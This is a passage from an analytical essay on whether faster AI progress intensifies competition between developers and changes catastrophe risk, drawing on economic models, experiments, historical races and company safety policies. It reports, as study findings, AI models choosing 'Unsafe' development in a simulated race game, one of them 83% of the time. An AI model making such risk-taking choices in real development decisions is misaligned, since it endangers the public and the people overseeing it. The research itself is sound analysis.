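Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. The best available estimate is about 9%. It comes from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and from the 16 points the company's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain over those 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

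But the 9% is an average, and the effect is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an April 2026 Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors.

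None of this proves that the process can sustain itself. Even if AI accounts for most of a recent acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded about Anthropic, progress could still depend on a growing supply of chips and staff. Better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, and researchers may run out of easy improvements. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. For example, a program that runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast, after which progress depends on whatever AI has not improved. Progress would then speed up only temporarily, with the leader pulling ahead in capability until the follower caught up at the same bottleneck.

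Developers may race for compounding leads long before anyone knows whether such leads exist. A company that believes a three-month lead at the right moment will decide the contest has a strong reason to hurry now. In Gan's model, doubling the effect of a head start on the odds of winning pushes labs to the maximum research share and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Halving it cuts the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

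### When a large lead ends the race

In the 1980s, economists studying patent races found that a lead can also reduce competition. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing for a single prize. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck. The leader then makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a patent race in the laboratory and likewise found that average effort was highest when players were tied.

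A follower may give up even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) explains why, using a model of two firms that gain experience at the same rate. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it is always more likely to make the discovery next. If both stayed in until the end, both would expect to lose money. But the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, and from then on it will never quit. The follower can foresee having to drop out later, so it drops out at once.

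A follower has more reason to keep competing if it can overtake the leader. It might complete an early stage of research first by luck, or make progress that the leader notices only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues show that in such races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower quits only once it is far behind. AI developers are closer to this case, because they can keep new models secret for months and an unexpected method can put a follower ahead.

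If leads in AI compound, these results suggest that racing would be most intense early, before one developer is clearly ahead. Later, the leader would have more room to work on safety, though the patent models don't imply that it would do so.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI laggards would leave so readily. The follower in the 1983 model quits because two firms cannot both make money. A patent excludes the loser from the market, but an AI company can stay in business in second place, so it has less reason to leave. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also notes that research in these older models creates no shared risk of disaster. A firm can therefore end its losses by dropping out of a patent race, whereas a firm that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to that risk. A laggard may also respond by taking less care instead of making less effort, as the title of *Falling Behind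 Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates.

### When rivals can copy

Fast imitation shortens leads, which in the two-team model leaves less room for safety. But that model holds the value of the prize constant. If rivals can soon offer something just as good, arriving first is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Gan works out the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research then moves all the others forward, so speeding up brings the shared danger closer without putting the lab ahead. The race disappears, and the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one. In practice, publication would have a weaker effect, because companies release findings late and keep some private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the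 published findings.

Some evidence suggests that developers catch up where they trail their rivals. Raman and colleagues compared developers' new models with the best rival in categories such as coding and mathematics. A gap that was 10 rating points wider before a release went with 4.8 points more improvement afterwards. This does not prove imitation, since a developer may find it easier to improve where it is weak. Customers are also spreading their use across more developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. A small lead is worth less in a market like that than in a winner-takes-all contest, although OpenRouter handles only part of AI use.

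Slow imitation may be the worst case, because the leader's advantage is short but still worth racing for. Faster progress could give developers even more reason to race by making each month of exclusivity more valuable, unless AI tools also shorten the time rivals need to copy a model. If copying always takes four months, for example, doubling the pace of progress doubles the leader's capability lead during those months.

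## What speed does to the risk when rivalry stays the same

Faster progress could change the probability of catastrophe even if it did not change how hard developers compete. It shortens the time people live with each dangerous capability, which lowers state risk, but also the time they have to prepare for the next one, which can raise step risk.

### Two worked cases

In the earlier example of state risk, criminals have a 1% chance each year of designing a virus with AI until defences are ready. If that takes 20 years, the cumulative hazard, H, is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, or about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the defence arrives after 10 years and the chance falls to 9.5%. (The earlier figure of 9.6% for ten years applied the hazard once a year instead of continuously.)

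Now suppose the danger comes from the advances themselves. Developers pass through a fixed series of capability levels, with a total step hazard of 0.5 spread evenly over the period. If nobody learns anything about safety, the chance of catastrophe is 39% at any speed. But suppose safety knowledge grows steadily and cuts the danger of later steps at a rate of 10% a year. Over a period of T years, the cumulative hazard is then:

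H = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) / (0.1T)

This gives a 19% chance of catastrophe over 20 years and 27% over 10. Speed raises the risk here because developers take more of the steps before researchers have learned much.

Real AI development probably involves both kinds of risk, so the table also combines them:

| Source of risk | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 1% a year | 18% | 9.5% |
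| Step hazard, no safety progress | 39% | 39% |
| Step hazard, with safety progress | 19% | 27% |
| Step hazard with safety progress, plus state hazard of 1% a year | 34% | 34% |
| Step hazard with safety progress, plus state hazard of 0.1% a year | 21% | 28% |

With a state hazard of 1% a year, the two effects of speed almost cancel. Going much faster or slower would be worse, with a 36% chance of catastrophe over five years and a 41% chance over forty. With a state hazard of 0.1% a year, the slower path is clearly safer.

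The lower figure is closer to some published estimates for dangers other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes estimates of existential risk this century from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. Spread evenly over the century, these add up to about 0.09% a year. But they leave out the state risk from AI, as well as catastrophes that kill very many people without ending civilisation, which are more likely than existential ones.

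### When faster growth makes civilisation safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the fullest economic argument that speed can reduce risk. The risk it studies is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the paper's first model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. The risk at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time civilisation spends there, so doubling the speed halves the risk at every level.

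Faster growth therefore lowers the total risk if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard rate then stays constant, and even a low constant rate eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world sent back to 1924. It might be safer for a while, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

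They also explain why advanced technology might bring safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Risk may then rise at first and later fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that by only about 0.7 percentage points.

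In a 2019 discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate ought to fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. The objection treats the danger as step risk, which the 2024 paper calls *transition risk*. There the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time each advance takes but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, so without a policy response the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1):

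- If ζ is 0.5, the risk falls by 29%.
- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference.
- If ζ is 1.5, the risk rises by 41%.

For AI, ζ might exceed 1 if a team that can watch one training run closely has to watch two at once. It might be below 1 if one precaution protects against several experiments, as when a city monitors its wastewater for new viruses. In the paper's model, good policy raises the value of ζ at which speed becomes harmful, but mainly when experiments can share precautions.

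The optimistic result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools and policies improve at their own pace, cutting the hazard rate in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. Civilisation may survive if dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances faster than linearly. An acceleration in AI capabilities may be closer to this case, because it need not speed up the institutions that keep AI safe.

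In *Existential Risk and Growth* (revised 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive, and possibly high, growth rate. This is an argument against permanent stagnation, but a government can't use it to tell whether AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

### How much safety research fits in at each level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when developers hurry, they get less safety research done before AI reaches each new level of capability. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's *capability frontier* is the level of AI it has developed or deployed, and its *safety range* is the highest level it can handle safely. Ordinary AI research raises the frontier, while safety research extends the range. Development is safe only while the frontier stays within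 the range.

If developers replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study each one. Unless they work faster, they learn less before the next model arrives, so the frontier is more likely to overtake the safety range. Tests can warn of this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a warning has little value if the developer cannot stop.

They also describe the main reason to doubt this effect, which is that safety research may depend more on stronger models than on calendar time. Results from weak models may not hold for powerful ones, and powerful models may do much of the safety research themselves. In the step-risk example above, if doubling the pace of AI also made safety knowledge grow twice as fast, the chance of catastrophe would be 19% at either speed.

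But stronger models don't produce that result just by making each month of research more valuable. Suppose a month of safety research yields 1 unit of knowledge with today's model and 3 units with its successor. A year with each model yields 48 units. Six months with each yields only 24, even though the successor is just as useful as before. To reach 48 units in half the time, researchers would have to get twice as much done each month with the same model, for example by running twice as many copies of it on safety problems.

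The benefit of stronger models affects when to slow down. If the developer spends 4 months with today's model and 20 with its successor, the same two years yield 64 units instead of 48. This supports moving fairly quickly at first and slowing down later, rather than moving fast throughout. Moving quickly at first also carries a risk, because early models are deployed with less protection.

How well this works depends on how far a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard rate, and Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that there is no estimate of this. Some protection also depends on laws, treaties and public debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help with political deliberation, but legislatures and rival governments would still need time to agree. The assumption that safety takes calendar time is therefore more secure for these social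 responses than for technical research.

### Whether a pause leads to a sudden jump

Opponents of slowing down warn that computing power would keep growing during a pause, creating an *overhang* that would let developers advance very quickly once the pause ended. Society might then have even less time to adjust to each new level of AI capability.

Gan assumes that a lab's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. If the lab then puts the usual half of it into capability research, Gan's equations imply a takeoff of about 11 months instead of 18. The lab would reach the final capability level only about five months later than without the pause, and it would have less time with the strongest models, when safety research may be most useful.

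The best reply is that a developer with more computing power doesn't have to use it to go faster. After a year's pause, the lab in Gan's model would need only one eighth of its computing power for capability research to follow its original 18-month path, and could use much of the rest for safety. In one plan Gan studies, the lab first works only on safety, then follows the original path and puts all its spare computing power into safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its safety limit, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

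Customers would get no service for the first two years, and a company probably wouldn't choose that voluntarily. But the comparison shows that the danger of an overhang depends on what developers do after a pause. A pause could waste much of the time it gained if nothing limited the pace afterwards. The overhang might also be smaller than Gan assumes if investors would not keep paying for the chips.

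### Whether speed could steady relations between states

Another argument for speed concerns war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it.

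Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's concept of the *security dilemma*. When a state arms to protect itself, its rival may think it is preparing to attack, arm in response and perhaps even strike first. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, as it did between 1945 and 1962 during the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than a missile force because much of it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps thinks a quick and visible path to AGI would shorten this uncertain period. Governments could then use AGI to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid starting a war by mistake.

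Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that fast, uncontrolled competition is itself the danger. He points out that companies' reports on new models typically describe days or weeks of outside testing, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition.

Most of the benefit Kreps describes seems to come from visibility rather than speed, which is the weak point in her argument. She assumes that governments can see rivals' test results and the scale of their training runs, but acknowledges that a state that reveals this may put itself at a disadvantage. If governments could agree to share such information, they could also share it while AI progressed more slowly. Without such an agreement, faster progress would give them less time to work out what a rival was doing. Kreps also expects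 full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it is only a few years away, faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty by much less.

### What delay costs

Slowing down also delays some benefits of AI that could save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

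His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success raised the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but in practice the choice is usually whether to wait a little longer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, would die during a year's delay. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

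That test is easy to pass if the danger is high and safety research works. In the racing model discussed earlier, one month of delay at full speed cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that month would save more than 160 million lives in expectation and lose about 5 million. In Bostrom's own models, it is also best to wait in many such cases, usually for less than ten years. He often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

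In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and so ignores the future generations that extinction would prevent. He also doubts that most people would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a very long life, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes that risk. Bostrom says he left future generations for later work. Including them would make longer delays worthwhile, because even a small reduction in extinction risk would protect far more lives than would be lost during a short delay.

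The economic benefits of speed depend heavily on how much people value becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones asks how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom notes in his summary that the answer is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number often called *risk aversion*.

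Suppose a person consumes ten times the amount that makes life barely worth living, and AI would raise this another tenfold. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and the person should accept up to a 50% chance of death. If it is 2, extra consumption adds so little value that the limit falls to about 9%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when risk aversion is above 1, a society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate, which makes wealth alone a weak reason to hurry. Longer lives are a stronger reason, since Jones finds that they greatly increase the risk worth taking.

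### Speeding up protection instead

Another option besides changing the overall pace of progress is to change the order in which technologies arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quotes Bostrom's 2014 principle of *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise suggest that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

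In the step-risk example, doubling the growth of safety knowledge from 10% to 20% a year lowers the chance of catastrophe over 10 years from 27% to 19%. Stretching the same advances over 20 years has the same effect, but it also delays the benefits of AI and doubles the time people live with any state risk. On the growth argument, a contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argues that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety while growing at the same rate, instead of hurrying through the dangerous period.

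It is hard to tell protective technology from dangerous technology. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes AI more useful to both customers and criminals. Better safety can also encourage developers to take more risks, as Stafford and colleagues showed with their models. AI itself might be protective. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a well-aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity survive other dangerous inventions, which is a reason to want it before those inventions arrive.

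Vaccines, secure software and systems for detecting new diseases protect people even if no AI developer slows down. Slowing the dangerous technologies is much harder than building these defenses, because competition discourages the restraint it requires.

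## What experiments and past races show

The models of racing make assumptions about how developers respond to rivals, and experiments, role-playing exercises and past races can test some of them. Several of these tests suggest that people hurry when they fear being beaten, but none compares the same rivals under faster and slower progress.

### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points,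 worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in each round.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move carried a 10% risk of a setback but turned a tie into a win, raising expected earnings from 59 points to 99. If both players kept choosing Unsafe, however, they would tie again and could lose almost everything.

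Fernández Domingos and Han compared the results with a simulated population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the simulation's main predictions, which differ greatly from what people did:

| Maximum risk of setback | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
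|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Earnings are expected points per player in a nine-round game, and the actual shares leave out the first round. Adding more random behaviour improves the simulation's fit, but mainly by weakening the link between a strategy's earnings and how often players use it.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's general attitude to risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

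The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often than members of the other groups, but they also differed in other ways. About 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences in how often the three groups chose Unsafe are no longer statistically significant.

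### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation with new players.

The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was only about 1.3 and just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

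The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. But this result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who are ahead taking more risks.

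Reckless players also tended to win. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This matters because, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster.

The experiment has two larger gaps. Every player had a rival, so the results cannot separate the Unsafe choices caused by competition from those players would have made anyway. Every race also ran at the same speed, so the experiment cannot show how acceleration affects players' choices.

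A setback in the experiment also ruined only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would ruin the loser of the race too. In Tan's model, this shared loss makes holding back less attractive. Real developers might therefore take more risks than these players did, although they would also have much more than £2 to lose.

### AI models and role-players

Pham and colleagues repeated the game with AI models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also used a much wider variety of strategies than any single model. In games with three to five players, risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals.

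These results could matter if companies let AI agents make development decisions, but they are poor evidence of how human executives behave. The models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Describing the same game with a different story and code letters changed the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

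Role-playing exercises are more realistic but give researchers less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the observations of three facilitators who had overseen 43 games since 2020.

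Companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Some players signed agreements to slow down and then secretly continued their research. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which fits poorly with models that assume a single winner.

In the games, governments that began negotiating only near the end usually ran out of time to find terms both sides could accept. Faster progress could cause the same problem in reality by leaving less time for diplomacy.

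It is hard to know how much of this behaviour came from the players, because the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The rules also allow secret research, which makes cheating easier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare games with faster and slower technological progress, so their work is more useful for suggesting how a race might go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

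### Rushed science

The best evidence that competition causes haste comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) start from the premise that each extra month of work improves the result but gives a rival another month to publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so scientists who work on them have more reason to stop early.

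Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality scores for every structure. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations it would bring. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

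Promising proteins might be harder to solve, which would also explain the lower quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide range of proteins, with less emphasis on publishing first. The link between promise and low quality was weaker for these groups, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, and found that researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they expected more competition.

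Some of the fear behind this haste was mistaken. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025) describes Hill and Stein's survey of 877 structural biologists. On average, the biologists put the chance of being beaten to publication at 27%, when it was actually 3%. They expected a beaten paper to lose 59% of its citations, when the actual loss was 21%. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations, roughly 25 times the true expected loss of 0.6%. The 3% may be low partly because everyone hurries, since a team that slowed down would be easier to beat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

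The damage from haste is also easier to repair in biology than it might be in AI. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A developer that lost control of a powerful AI system might be unable to correct the mistake. That should make AI developers more careful than biologists, but it also means the same amount of haste could do far more damage.

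### When the rival was weaker than it looked

Governments have also overestimated their rivals. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because American and British scientists feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists worked mainly on a small reactor programme. In late 1944, American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

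The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost none of his colleagues followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told a government hearing in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

By then the Americans were trying to end the war with Japan, and President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The first test took place in July 1945, during thunderstorms that the project's chief meteorologist had warned about, and fallout drifted over ranches that nobody had evacuated. A mistaken belief about Germany had helped start the race, but the Americans kept hurrying after they corrected it because they had found other reasons to.

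In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States overestimated a rival's progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist. A new estimate in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true figure was probably about four. The United States was already ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

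Rapid technical progress made it believable that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent. But most of the danger came from American overestimates of how many missiles the Soviets had built. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the actual American lead, and the resulting crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

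The United States could make a similar mistake about China and AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that the two countries are already racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could start the very race its supporters think has already begun. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so a mistaken belief about a rival could last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

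### What AI companies have done

Google's response to ChatGPT is a well-documented case of a company becoming less cautious because of a rival. By 2021 Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly because false answers could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI. Google already had the technology, so it was reacting to a rival's product rather than to a faster pace of research.

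Changes in testing times are harder to explain. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, whereas OpenAI said its methods had become more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be true, as Brundage suggested in a similar comparison across the industry.

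AI progress also sped up over those years, but that does not prove that the faster pace shortened the tests. Companies were releasing models more often, and a small update to a model testers have already examined may need less work than a new one.

Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take, give more direct evidence that rivals can affect those precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

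Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop development over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Both frameworks are consistent with the assumption that a developer's caution depends on its rivals, but a clause permitting less care does not prove that a company has taken less care. If faster AI progress shortened Anthropic's lead, the conditions for a pause in its clause would be harder to meet, even if its managers were as cautious as before.

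Companies have also held back despite competition. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for several months of testing, even after ChatGPT succeeded. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research, releasing it only in 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Developers also paused training and delayed releases in 2026, while AI was still improving quickly. Rivalry and rapid progress therefore do not always lead to haste, but we cannot tell from these cases whether the companies would have waited longer without that pressure.

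### How to test for an effect of acceleration

To test whether faster progress intensifies races, an experiment would have to vary speed and rivalry separately. Doubling both step sizes in the game by Fernández Domingos and Han would not be enough. The winner is whoever is ahead when the game ends, and increasing the players' steps from 1.5 and 1 to 3 and 2 doesn't change who is ahead.

Safety would have to take time instead. Players might advance towards a finish line at 10 or 20 points a minute, with each safety check taking one minute at either speed. Some would play against a rival and others alone, with the same reward for finishing early. Suppose people playing alone skipped 20% of the checks at the lower speed and 25% at the higher speed, while those with a rival skipped 40% and 60%. The higher speed would then increase skipping by 5 percentage points without a rival and 20 with one.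 The difference of 15 percentage points would be the extra skipping that speed causes by intensifying the race.

Company records could provide a similar comparison with real stakes. For each new model, researchers would need to know when it was ready for testing, when the company released it, which tests the company dropped, and how far the company was ahead of or behind its nearest rival. The number of testing days alone would be misleading, because automated tests take less time. A better measure would be the share of faults that testers find, which a company could estimate by planting some in a model. Researchers could use this measure as they used the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank to study races in biology.

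Researchers would also need events that change speed without changing rivalry. A new chip that every developer can buy might speed up the whole field without changing how many months ahead the leaders are. If testing then became less thorough, acceleration would be a likely cause. An unexpected release by one company, such as ChatGPT, puts pressure on rivals without necessarily speeding up the field, so rivalry would be the more likely cause of any change in testing. Models that a company builds only for internal research could serve as a comparison group, much like the publicly funded biologists, if the company doesn't also need them to stay ahead.

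The same records could test Gan's prediction that labs put a larger share of their computing power into capability research when they expect a shorter takeoff. Researchers would have to measure the actual pace of progress as well as the share. In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22, because computing power keeps growing.

There are only a few leading AI developers, so one or two unusual releases could hide a real effect or make it look like there is one when there isn't. An experiment is the more practical place to start because it could recruit hundreds of players and randomly assign them to different speeds of progress.

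## Whether rivals can slow down together

A developer that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, and the danger from its rivals remains. Whether rivals can slow down together depends partly on whether each can see what the others are doing and respond to it.

### Two firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A separate safety level represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1, so a racing firm's capability will eventually exceed it.

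There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate may jump as soon as capability passes the safety level, and it may keep growing as the gap widens. This is a state risk, meaning it lasts until safety catches up, so a pause doesn't remove it immediately.

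A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate, β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety level and then rise with it at speed g. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides how far above the safety level to go before it waits. Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

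- **At a low hazard**, only racing can last. Firms that start level at the safety level never settle into permanent pacing.
- **At an intermediate hazard**, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **At a high hazard**, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

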